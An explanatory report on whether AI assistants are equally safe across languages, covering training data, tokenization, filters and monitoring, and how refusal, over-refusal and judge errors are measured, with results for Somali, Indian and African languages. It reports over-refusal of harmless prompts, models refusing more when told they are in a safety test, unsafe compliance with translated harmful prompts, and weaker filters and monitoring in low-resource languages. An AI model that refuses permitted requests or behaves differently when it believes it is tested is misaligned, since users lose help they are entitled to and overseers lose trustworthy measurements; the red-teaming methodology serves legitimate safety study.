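# Whether AI Assistants Are Equally Safe in Every Language

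## How an assistant comes to behave safely, and where language enters

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system that produces text one small piece at a time. Their developers sell much the same product around the world, and the assistants reply in dozens of languages. Developers train them to behave safely, for example by refusing to help someone commit a poisoning or by telling a person with dangerous symptoms to see a doctor. Most safety training and testing happens in English and a few other widely written languages. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how far the safe behaviour carries over to other languages.

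Developers build safe behaviour into an assistant in stages, and language matters at every stage. Suppose a mother writes that her two-year-old daughter has had diarrhoea since yesterday, has passed no urine since morning and is hard to wake. She asks whether to give the girl tablets left over from her brother's illness. A good answer tells her to take the child to a hospital at once, because these are signs of severe dehydration. It also tells her not to give the tablets, and suggests small sips of oral rehydration solution on the way if the child is awake enough to drink. Now suppose one mother sends this message in English and another sends it in Amharic, the working language of Ethiopia's federal government.

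### Pretraining and the supply of text

Developing a model begins with pretraining, in which the developer gathers an enormous body of text and trains the model to predict each next piece of it. The model learns grammar, facts and habits of style from billions of these predictions. Developers seldom disclose how much of this text is in each language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release) describes only a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models, though it adds that "output quality varies by language".

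Researchers lack the real figures, so they use a language's share of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers have trained on. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses the same cutoffs as many other papers: a language with more than 1% of the archive is high-resource, one with 0.1% to 1% is medium-resource, and one with less than 0.1% is low-resource. The examples below come from *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023), except those for Amharic and Yoruba, which come from *UnifiedCrawl* (2024).

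| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Speakers (millions) | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.9% | 1,452 | High |
| German | 5.9% | 134 | High |
| Vietnamese | 1.03% | 85 | High |
| Swedish | 0.70% | 13 | Medium |
| Arabic | 0.67% | 274 | Medium |
| Hindi | 0.16% | 602 | Medium |
| Bengali | 0.093% | 272 | Low |
| Urdu | 0.027% | 231 | Low |
| Swahili | 0.0077% | 71 | Low |
| Amharic | 0.0036% | 60 | Low |
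| Yoruba | 0.0011% | 50 | Low |

These shares change slowly. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) put Russian at 6.1% and Korean at 0.78% in a crawl from September 2025, both a little above the shares Lai and colleagues listed. Besides African and Asian languages, the bottom tier includes Irish and Maltese, both official languages of the European Union, which each have less than 0.01%, according to *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024).

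The boundaries between these tiers are less exact than the percentages suggest. Lai and colleagues add a fourth tier below 0.01%, which would include Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Bengali is so close to the line between medium- and low-resource that *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) lists it as medium-resource by web share and as low-resource in the grouping used by a well-known safety test. Swahili's classification is disputed. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) calls it mid-resource because developers can find more safety data for it than for Hausa, though both languages fall in the lowest tier by web share.

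The table shows little relation between a language's number of speakers and its amount of text. Swedish has about ninety times Swahili's share of the archive but less than a fifth as many speakers. Estimates of speakers vary considerably, but a higher figure for Swahili, such as the 150 million given in *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), makes the mismatch larger. The three African languages also differ in how much text they have. *AfrIFact* (2026) reports that MADLAD, a cleaned collection of web text, contains 2,400 megabytes of Swahili, 509 of Amharic and 239 of Yoruba.

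A crawl counts web pages, and people do not always write online in the language they speak at home. Nigeria's official language is English, so a Yoruba speaker may do most of her schooling, office work and web publishing in English. People in Kenya and Uganda also use English alongside Swahili in public life. Amharic has a long written tradition, but much of it is on paper, and a far smaller share of people are online in Ethiopia than in Sweden. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of African languages about this, and most said they had trouble finding anything online in their own language.

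The way the archive is made also causes some of the shortage. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data leans towards English, and has asked speakers of other languages to suggest sites for it to visit. The software that labels each page by language can identify 160 languages, Vaughan reports, but not Chokwe or Acehnese. Pages in low- and medium-resource languages are also more likely to be pornographic or nonsensical, according to *Lost in Translation* (2023), and low-resource text tends to come from a narrower range of sources.

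The two answers to the mother in Ethiopia can first differ here. A model's training data includes advice on dehydrated children thousands of times in English and perhaps a handful of times in Amharic. Much of what the model learned in English carries over, but it may not reliably connect everyday Amharic phrases for "hard to wake" or "no urine" to the relevant medical knowledge.

### How words become tokens

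Before a model processes text, a component called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000 to 260,000 entries. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text. Because the sample is mostly English, common English words end up as single tokens, while an Amharic word may break into many fragments. In the worst case, it breaks into single bytes, three for each character of its Ethiopic script.

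In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured this on texts with the same meaning in 20 African languages, dividing each language's tokens per word by the figure for English. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median ratio was 1.88, and the ratio for Amharic was 7.4. The Amharic ratio somewhat overstates the burden on a whole message, because one Amharic word often expresses what takes two or three words in English. The burden is still large, and users can do nothing about it because the tokenizer's vocabulary is fixed before pretraining starts.

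Companies charge by the token and models write token by token, so the Amharic reply costs more and arrives more slowly. The extra tokens can also affect safety, because a model can take only a limited number into account at once, called its context window, and a long conversation fills that window sooner in Amharic. If the mother gave her daughter's age at the start and an hour later asks about a dose, the age may have dropped out of the window in Amharic while it is still there in English.

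### Alignment training

After pretraining, a model can continue any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions and has no tendency to decline dangerous ones. Alignment training teaches it to do both. Lai and colleagues describe the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Other people then rank several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Finally, the developer uses large-scale trial and error to train the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a written constitution, and hires crowd workers to choose between answers and to try to provoke bad ones.

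This stage depends on which languages the people ranking the answers can read. A reward model will score an Amharic answer even if no one ever ranked answers in Amharic, but the score then depends on whatever carried over from English.

Public safety datasets suggest how thin the supply is. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 of them for Hausa, Swahili and French. Material described by its makers as native writing sometimes turned out to be machine-translated English. They warn that a collection advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain, for one language, only a few hundred translated prompts checked by a single person. In one project that treated Hausa and Swahili identically, the Swahili translations passed the project's own quality threshold, but a set of the Hausa translations failed it. The audit found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in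 Hausa or Swahili.

Companies also hold private data that an audit of this kind cannot reach, so the situation inside them may be better than it appears, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 top-ranked models with published reports. Of these models, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate probing by testers) in several languages. Companies may do such work without reporting it.

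Alignment training determines what sort of answer the two mothers get. English examples will have taught the model to advise going to the hospital before it explains anything. That habit has to transfer to Amharic, and so does the judgement that a question about leftover tablets comes from a worried parent and deserves a reply. Such habits sometimes fail to transfer for reasons inside the model that researchers have only begun to work out.

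### From bare model to deployed assistant

The public rarely uses a model as it comes out of training. The company adds further layers around it, and the deployed assistant is the model plus those layers.

One layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. It might tell the model to mention emergency services when a user describes urgent symptoms. Developers commonly write it in English, so the model has to apply English instructions to a conversation in Amharic. The instructions can also be wrong for the user's location. For example, an American emergency number is no use in Addis Ababa.

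Another layer is the guard filter, a separate classifier that screens the user's request, the model's answer or both. It is trained on labelled examples. If few of those examples are in a given language, the filter may pass a dangerous request in that language that it would have stopped in English. It may also block the mother's question, which needed an answer within minutes, because it recognised "child" and "tablets" but missed the rest of her message.

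Monitoring backs up both. Companies log conversations, automatically flag suspicious ones and have staff investigate them. Their findings can inform the next round of training. If the automatic check works poorly in Amharic, or nobody on the team reads the language, a harmful answer to the second mother may go unnoticed, and the next version of the model may repeat it.

Claude shows how much the layers matter. Anthropic sells one set of trained parameters under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted customers, has looser ones. For its tests of harmful requests, Anthropic reports results both without a system prompt and with the one from its consumer website. These tests leave out the real-time checks and monitoring that run in production. They use Arabic, English, French, Hindi,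 Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, none of which is a low-resource language.

Academic researchers more often test bare models, especially open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Aziz and colleagues, for example, worked on small open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta. A failure in such a test does not prove that users of a finished product would see it, since a filter might catch it. But a start-up that builds an Amharic health service on a downloaded model does not get the original developer's filters, so its users may see such failures unless it installs its own.

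### Four behaviours under one word

People mean several things when they call an assistant safe. The most familiar is that it declines harmful requests, such as one for instructions to poison a relative. Another is that it answers acceptable ones, such as a parent's question about which household products are poisonous to toddlers. Developers have to measure the two together, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. Anthropic therefore tests harmful and harmless requests across the same 16 policy areas. Aziz and colleagues also separate the two kinds of request because a low refusal rate in a language might only reflect a general weakness at following instructions in it.

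The other two behaviours concern content. An assistant should state facts correctly and give health advice that does no harm. Health advice needs correct facts, but they aren't enough to make it safe. Every sentence in a reply about dehydration can be true, and the reply can still be dangerous if the assistant never tells the mother to leave for the hospital.

An assistant can match its English performance on one of these and fall well short on another, because they depend on different stages of training. To refuse a request for a poison, a model has to recognise the kind of request and produce a more or less standard sentence. A developer might teach that in a new language with a modest number of translated examples. Those examples would add nothing to what the model knows about Ethiopian history or the dosing of children's medicines, which comes mainly from pretraining. Conversely, in a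 language with plenty of web text but little safety data, an assistant could be well informed but too willing to help with harmful requests.

Health advice requires nearly all of a model's abilities at once. The model has to understand symptoms described in lay terms, connect them to the right medical knowledge, judge the urgency, and write clearly enough for a frightened reader to act. Poor command of a language can make a model look safe on one measure while causing harm on another, because a reply too garbled to help someone make a poison is also too garbled to help the mother with the sleeping child.

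## How a gap between languages is measured, and what can fake one

Researchers usually compare an assistant's safety in two languages by giving it the same requests in both and labelling each answer. Some of the requests are harmful and some are acceptable. Four rates summarise the labels:

- Harmful refusal rate = harmful requests that the model refuses ÷ all harmful requests
- Over-refusal rate = acceptable requests that the model refuses ÷ all acceptable requests
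- Unsafe response rate = harmful requests that the model answers in a way that helps the harm ÷ all harmful requests
- Selectivity = harmful refusal rate − over-refusal rate

A safety gap is the difference in one of these rates between one language and a reference language, usually English. Many papers call the unsafe response rate the "attack success rate".

Any one of these rates can be misleading on its own. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open-weight models on harmful requests in 60 languages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B both gave unsafe responses to 0.4% of the translated requests. But GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of harmless requests with similar wording, while Qwen refused 3.5%.

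Selectivity measures how well a model tells harmful requests from acceptable ones. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses at random. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 199 harmful and 200 acceptable requests in English and five Indian languages. Google's Gemma-3-27B refused 93.0% of the harmful requests in Kannada and 71.9% in English, so it looks 21 points safer in Kannada. But it also refused 14.5% of the acceptable requests in Kannada, against 1.0% in English, so its selectivity was only about 8 points higher. Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate for harmful requests was 12 points lower in Telugu than in English, but its selectivity was 24 points lower.

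Selectivity can't distinguish a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of acceptable ones from a model that refuses 70% and 0%. It also depends heavily on which acceptable requests the testers choose. Garg and colleagues used everyday ones, and no model refused more than 4% of them in English. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test in English and seven African languages, used harmless versions of harmful requests, such as how to "get an edge" in online exams instead of how to cheat in them. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of these in English. Some refusals of this kind may be reasonable. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who spoke the languages to check their labels, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones.

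### Answers that make no sense

The four rates leave out replies that neither refuse nor help. Suppose testers give an assistant 100 harmful prompts in English and the same 100 in language X.

| | English | Language X |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 60 |
| Unsafe answers | 10 | 10 |
| Answers that make no sense | 0 | 30 |
| Unsafe response rate | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful refusal rate | 90% | 60% |
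| Unsafe share of intelligible answers | 10% | 14.3% |

The unsafe response rates are equal, yet the assistant refuses far less often in X. The 10% rate measures the harm it does today, with one attempt per prompt. The 14.3% rate is a better estimate of the harm if users rephrase until they get a readable answer, or if the developer improves the model's command of X. That estimate holds only if the 30 garbled answers would have divided in the same way as the other 70. If all 30 had been unsafe, the rate would have been 40%.

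Real models produce figures like these. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. Gemma-2-9B refused all 100 in English. In Somali it gave 60 refusals, 10 harmful answers and 30 unclear ones, the same split as language X. Cohere's Aya-23-8B refused 83 prompts in English but only 5 in Somali, where 91 of its replies were unclear. Its harmful answers also fell, from 17 to 4, so its unsafe response rate makes it look safer in Somali. Dahir also tried 50 harmless Somali prompts. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of them and the other three models to 2% or fewer, so much of the problem was poor Somali in general.

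The same effect can rank languages in the wrong order. Akinode and colleagues had native speakers label five models' answers to 50 harmful prompts as "jailbroken" (unsafe), "refused" or "deflected" (off-target). Igbo looks safer than Swahili by its share of unsafe answers, 22% against 29%, even though the models refused only 27% of the Igbo prompts and 62% of the Swahili ones. They deflected half of the Igbo prompts. Unsafe answers can also rise for a while as comprehension improves. Between Grok-3 and Grok-4.3, off-target replies to one set of Amharic prompts fell from 50% to 27%, while unsafe answers rose from 13% to 18%.

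A large unclassified remainder does not prove that a model failed in a language, however. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), by Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, which shares its main title with the 2023 report on web text, had a judge decide whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. In Hindi, refusals and harmful answers added up to only 49.9%. Some answers in neither category were plainly evasive, such as a reply to a Kannada request for a phishing email that gave facts about Karnataka's silk and sandalwood. The researchers treat the remainder as a breakdown specific to Indian languages, but their English figures add up to 44.0%, leaving an even larger remainder.

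The testing software's limit on answer length can also distort results, because answers in Indian scripts use more tokens than English ones and get cut off sooner. Garg and colleagues raised the limit for those languages, but Qwen2.5-72B still reached it in 20% of its answers to harmful Telugu prompts and in none of its answers to harmful English prompts. A grader who sees only the start of an answer may miss the harmful part.

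### When the judge misses more in one language

Labelling thousands of answers by hand in many languages is slow and expensive, so most researchers use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's answers. Judges make mistakes, and may make more of them in one language than in another.

Suppose an assistant gives unsafe answers to exactly 10% of harmful prompts in both English and Telugu. The judge catches 95% of the unsafe English answers but only 60% of the unsafe Telugu ones. In both languages, it wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers. Out of 1,000 answers in each language, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe:

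- English: 95 unsafe answers caught + 18 false alarms = 113, or 11.3%
- Telugu: 60 unsafe answers caught + 18 false alarms = 78, or 7.8%

Telugu looks safer by 3.5 points, and the judge has created the whole difference.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that statisticians first worked out for medical screening tests. Applied to unsafe answers, it takes this form:

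true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For English this gives (11.3 − 2) ÷ (95 − 2), and for Telugu (7.8 − 2) ÷ (60 − 2). Both come to 10%.

The correction works only if testers know the judge's error rates in each language, which means having native speakers label a sample of answers. In the example, measuring the error rates only in English and reusing them for Telugu would put the Telugu rate at 6.2% and widen the false gap from 3.5 points to 3.8. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this shortcut in comparisons between models rather than languages, but the arithmetic is the same. On a set of biology questions, the shortcut identified the wrong model as the better one with high confidence.

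A weak judge also makes the corrected figure less certain. Suppose native speakers label 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers in each language. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives the corrected 10% a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points in English and 4.6 in Telugu, even with unlimited test prompts.

False alarms matter most when unsafe answers are rare. If 1% of answers were actually unsafe, the English judge would flag 2.9%, and about two-thirds of those would be safe. A small difference in false-alarm rates between languages could then look like a large difference in safety.

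### How reliable judges have proved

Garg and colleagues found a problem similar to the Telugu example. Their judge, Gemma-4-31B, labelled answers as refusal, compliance or unusable, and a native speaker of each Indian language reviewed 320 of its labels in that language. The reviewers accepted between 93% and 96% of the labels in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Kannada, but only 78.8% in Telugu. In all 68 Telugu disagreements, the judge had labelled as a refusal an answer that the reviewer considered compliance, an error that makes a model look safer than it is when the prompts are harmful.

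Comparing Gemma with a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, did not reveal the problem. The two agreed on 93.9% of a larger Telugu sample, about as often as in the other languages. Two judges can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The evidence against Gemma is also limited, because it comes from a single Telugu reviewer who could see Gemma's labels, and 4 of the 16 prompts account for 46 of the disagreements.

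Akinode and colleagues had a firmer standard, the majority vote of three native speakers. They compared three judges with it, using the labels jailbroken, refused and deflected:

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
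| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

The two newer judges did better on average, though worse than GPT-4.1 in Swahili. No judge agreed with the native speakers on more than 63% of the Amharic answers, and Akinode and colleagues suspect the Ethiopic script is the cause. They give no agreement figure for English, so the table shows differences among African languages but not how far they all trail English.

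Other checks have found smaller differences. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), had native speakers check 100 labels in each of several languages. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 in English, 0.72 in Telugu and 0.70 in Bengali. It was also 0.72 in German, which has abundant text, so a shortage of text cannot be the whole explanation. The judge read answers in the original language because it was less accurate on English translations in early trials. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, in *IndicSafe* (2026), audited 5% of a GPT-4o judge's labels and found agreement of about 0.64 on a similar scale. That figure pools all their languages, so it could hide low agreement in one of them.

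Another approach is to give a judge the same content in many languages and see whether its verdict changes. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) did this on general tasks and found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 across 25 languages, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But a judge can be consistent and wrong. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), giving a judge extra reference material raised its accuracy on a set of exam questions from 56.2% to 58.5%, while its kappa fell from 0.55 to 0.50.

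Many researchers skip these checks in the languages where they are most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges. In 23, the researchers compared the judge's ratings with people's ratings or known answers in at least one language. Sometimes they did this only in English, including in one case where the judge rated conversations in five languages. In 15 of the 33 papers, all the judges came from one model family.

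Judges disagree partly about what counts as safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku marked most English answers in regulated fields as unsafe because, by its criteria, an AI should not give such advice at all. Other judges accepted many of them. Judges also sometimes refuse to label an answer. Dahir's judge, a version of Claude Sonnet, declined to label 34 of 800 answers, 22 of them Somali, and Dahir labelled those by hand. Dropping them would have removed more Somali answers than English ones. A joint exercise by several governments, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), concluded that people still need to check judges' labels, especially for subtle harms.

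### What translation does to a test

Most multilingual tests start from English prompts, so a translator's mistakes become part of the test. A mistranslation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and an assistant that rightly answers it may count as failing to refuse. A garbled translation can draw a puzzled reply, which also lowers the refusal rate. In both cases, the assistant looks less safe in that language than it is. Bad translation can also make an assistant look safer than it is, if it would have given a useful answer to the same request written by a fluent speaker.

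Researchers check translations with software and with native speakers. Garg and colleagues translated their harmful prompts with Claude Opus and scored the translations with COMET-Kiwi, a program that rates a translation from 0 to 1 without a human translation to compare it with. The average was 0.87, with little difference between languages. The score reflects fluency and fidelity, but a translation that scores well may still have lost the harmful intent. Native speakers checked only a small sample for that. In the study by Akinode and colleagues, two native speakers of each language corrected the machine translations of every prompt.

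Translation tools may also refuse to translate harmful text. Garg and colleagues had to drop one prompt because Claude would not translate it into Hindi. If this happens often, the most harmful prompts are left out of the test. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the harmful phrases in each English prompt with labelled blanks, translating the remaining harmless text, and then filling in the blanks in the target language.

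Even when a translation is perfect, the model may be more familiar with the English prompts. Dahir took these from two well-known public test sets, which developers may have used in safety training, but the Somali versions had almost certainly never appeared in that training. Part of the measured gap could therefore come from the model's familiarity with the English test.

The instructions around a prompt can also change the result. When Garg and colleagues told models, in the language of the prompt, that they were taking part in a formal safety test, refusals of harmful requests rose by 10.6 points in English and by 14.4 in the Indian languages. The average refusal rate went from being about 3 points higher in English to about 1 point higher in the Indian languages.

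### Prompts that fit the place

A translated prompt usually keeps its American or European setting, and speakers of the language may never ask anything like it. Akinode and colleagues therefore used three sets of harmful prompts. They translated the first from an established English test without changing its setting. For the second, they adapted the same test with African names and institutions. For the third, writers in Nigeria wrote new prompts in English, which translators then fitted to each language. The table gives unsafe response rates in English, then the average for the seven African languages.

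| Model | Western setting | Adapted to Africa | Written for Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.0% / 15.0% | 23.0% / 28.1% | 23.6% / 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0.0% / 19.3% | 12.0% / 20.3% | 22.2% / 19.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% / 4.4% | 11.0% / 7.9% | 19.8% / 12.2% |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that translated tests understate the risk to African users, and for most models they do. But with the African prompts, the rate of unsafe responses rose even more in English, so the gap between languages shrank or changed sign. DeepSeek appears far less safe in African languages than in English when tested only with the Western prompts, but slightly safer when tested only with the African ones. This may be because models have been trained more to refuse the familiar English prompts.

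The refusal rates complicate this. GPT-4o refused 68% of the prompts written for Africa when they were in English and 53% when they were in the African languages, because it gave many more off-target replies in those languages. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost equally often in both. All these figures also depend on the GPT-4.1 judge, whose labels often differed from those of native speakers.

Neuwinger and colleagues changed less of each prompt. They kept its template and filled the blanks with a local group, event or institution, sometimes adjusting the wording to fit. This lowered the unsafe response rate for five of the seven models on one set of prompts and six of the seven on another. Local prompts are therefore not always harder to refuse, but they expose different failures. When the wording was held fixed, local and generic versions succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half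 of the harmful behaviours that succeeded in either version succeeded in both.

Some harms have no close English counterpart. The African prompts include requests for help with forging results from WAEC and JAMB, which run Nigeria's main school-leaving and university entrance exams, and with scams carried out through religious channels. Others might involve a slur that only one community would recognise. Testers can translate such requests into English, but the English refusal rate is a poor baseline if few English speakers would make them. For these harms, the refusal rate in the original language matters more than its gap with English. Graders also need local knowledge, since they cannot flag a slur they don't recognise.

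### Chance, and asking more than once

Even with perfect prompts and labels, a test covers only a sample of what people might ask. Suppose 300 harmful prompts produce 15 unsafe answers, a rate of 5%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%. If another language gives 24 unsafe answers, or 8%, the margin on the 3-point difference is nearly 4 points, and chance alone could explain it. Getting the margin on the 5% down to 1 point takes about 1,800 prompts.

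Testers can learn more from a small sample by comparing a model's responses to the two versions of each prompt. Dahir counted the prompts that a model refused in only one language. Gemma-2-9B refused 40 prompts only in English and none only in Somali, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

A large number of test prompts can give false confidence. Neuwinger and colleagues made 216,486 prompts from 200 English originals, but variants of one original tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would. Comparing many languages can also produce false gaps. If a tester compares 60 languages with English at the usual 5% significance level, about three will show a gap by chance even if none exists. Garg and colleagues guarded against this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grew.

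Finally, the same prompt can get different answers, because assistants normally choose their words with some randomness. Suppose 5% of the answers in a single run are unsafe. Perhaps 5% of the prompts always draw an unsafe answer and the rest never do. Or perhaps every prompt has a 5% chance of drawing one each time, in which case someone who sends the same request ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one. Researchers can't tell which is true from one run, and the mix of the two may differ between languages. Garg, Akinode, Dahir and their colleagues all switched the randomness off, which makes their results easier to reproduce but hides this variation. Small changes to the prompt can also affect whether the answer is safe. Neuwinger and colleagues filled the blanks in each template several times, and found that testing only one version would have missed about half of the templates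 that could draw an unsafe answer.

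## How often assistants refuse harmful requests in different languages

The largest gaps between languages appear in small open-weight models tested without a product's filters and monitoring. Commercial models show smaller gaps, and some fail more often in English than in any other language. Developers' own figures look better still, but Anthropic's published figures exclude low-resource languages.

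### Small open-weight models in Somali

In a test published in May 2026, Dahir gave four small models the same 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali. The prompts cover seven kinds of harm, including fraud, hate speech, malware and self-harm. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, translated them. For both languages, each model received the same English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". The table also shows the share of 50 harmless Somali prompts that each model refused and, in the last column, each model's selectivity in Somali.

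| Model | Harmful prompts refused, English | Harmful prompts refused, Somali | Unsafe answers, Somali | Unclear answers, Somali | Harmless prompts refused, Somali | Selectivity, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 4% | 56 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 12% | 13 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 0% | 7 points |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 34% | −29 points |

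The refusal rate fell by 40 to 93 percentage points. Chance cannot explain these drops, since even the smallest, Gemma's, is between 31 and 50 points after allowing for sampling error. Refusals fell in every category of harm, by an average of 53 points for misinformation and 80 for privacy, but these averages are rough because each category had only 10 to 20 prompts.

Dahir reread the 30 Somali answers that counted as unsafe and found only nine coherent passages of Somali, all written by Gemma. The others were short assertions, computer code mixed with several languages, or broken and repetitive Somali. Gemma refused most reliably in Somali, but it was also the only model that could write a readable harmful answer in the language. The other three models did little harm because they could barely write Somali.

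Aya refused harmless Somali prompts more often than harmful ones, so its selectivity is negative. Somali is not one of the 23 languages Cohere lists for the model. People can still use a downloaded model in languages it doesn't support, and Aya's result shows what can happen when they do.

Several features of the test could exaggerate the gap. Three of the models ran in compressed versions, and compression may damage a model's Somali more than its English. The safety instruction was in English, so it may have had more effect on English conversations. Dahir added the harmless prompts after seeing the first results and was the only person to label the answers to them. These features are unlikely to explain a fall from 100% to 7%, but the selectivity figures are less certain than the refusal rates.

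### Ten models in twelve South Asian languages

*IndicSafe*, published in March 2026, covers more languages and some much larger models. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Gujarati, Punjabi, Nepali and Urdu. Of these, 330 concern harms such as caste discrimination, religious hatred, political manipulation and false health claims. Another 125 are harmless, such as a question about the capital of Kerala, and 45 are deliberately ambiguous. GPT-4o labelled all 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The table gives each model's results across all languages and prompts.

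| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 | 78.7% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| Cohere Command A | 59.2% | 12.9% | 8.8% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 56.9% | 7.6% | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 56.4% | 8.7% | 22.7% | 12.2% |
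| Cohere Command R | 33.8% | 33.5% | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

These rates combine harmful and harmless prompts, so they don't measure how often the assistants refused harmful requests. The labels also overlap. GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to label an appropriate refusal "safe" and required it to label a factually wrong answer "unsafe". Only 4.6% of Qwen's answers were labeled safe although 25% of its prompts were harmless, so it must have failed on most of the harmless prompts too. Many of its "unsafe" answers may therefore be ordinary errors.

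Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also emphasise that, for the same model and prompt, all the translations received the same label only 12.8% of the time. For example, answers to the question of whether Brahmins are superior to other castes were labelled unsafe in Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Some of this inconsistency comes from the judge's errors. When the researchers checked 400 answers, they found 33 unsafe answers labelled safe and 15 harmless answers labelled unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If a judge made errors at random at that rate, a model that behaved identically in all 12 languages would get 12 matching labels only about 22% of the time (0.88 to the power of 12). The observed 12.8% is lower, so some real inconsistency probably remains, but far less than a reader would infer from that figure alone.

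Hindi and Marathi had higher shares of safe answers, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers. Five of the ten highest rates of ambiguous answers were in Odia, led by Qwen at 53.8%. The share of safe answers varied more across languages for some models than for others, with a standard deviation of 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 points for Command A.

Cutting answers short probably contributed to the ambiguity. The researchers stopped every answer at 200 tokens, a tight limit for languages that need many tokens per word. In one published example, the judge marked a Kannada answer about religious conversion as ambiguous because it was incomplete. The researchers checked two tokenizers and found no unknown tokens in any of the 12 languages, but those tokenizers came from other models, and the check does not show how many answers the limit cut short.

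*IndicSafe* is most useful for measuring over-refusal, because it includes 125 harmless prompts that models should not refuse. Mistral refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. Qwen refused 33.6% in Hindi, 26.4% in Malayalam and between 21% and 24% in Marathi, Nepali, Gujarati and Bengali. Llama 4 was the only other model with one of the ten highest rates, refusing 23.2% in Telugu. These high rates don't correspond to how much text is available in each language. Qwen refused most often in Hindi, which has more text online than any other language tested. Across all models and languages, the refusal rate on harmless prompts was much lower, between 4% and 9%.

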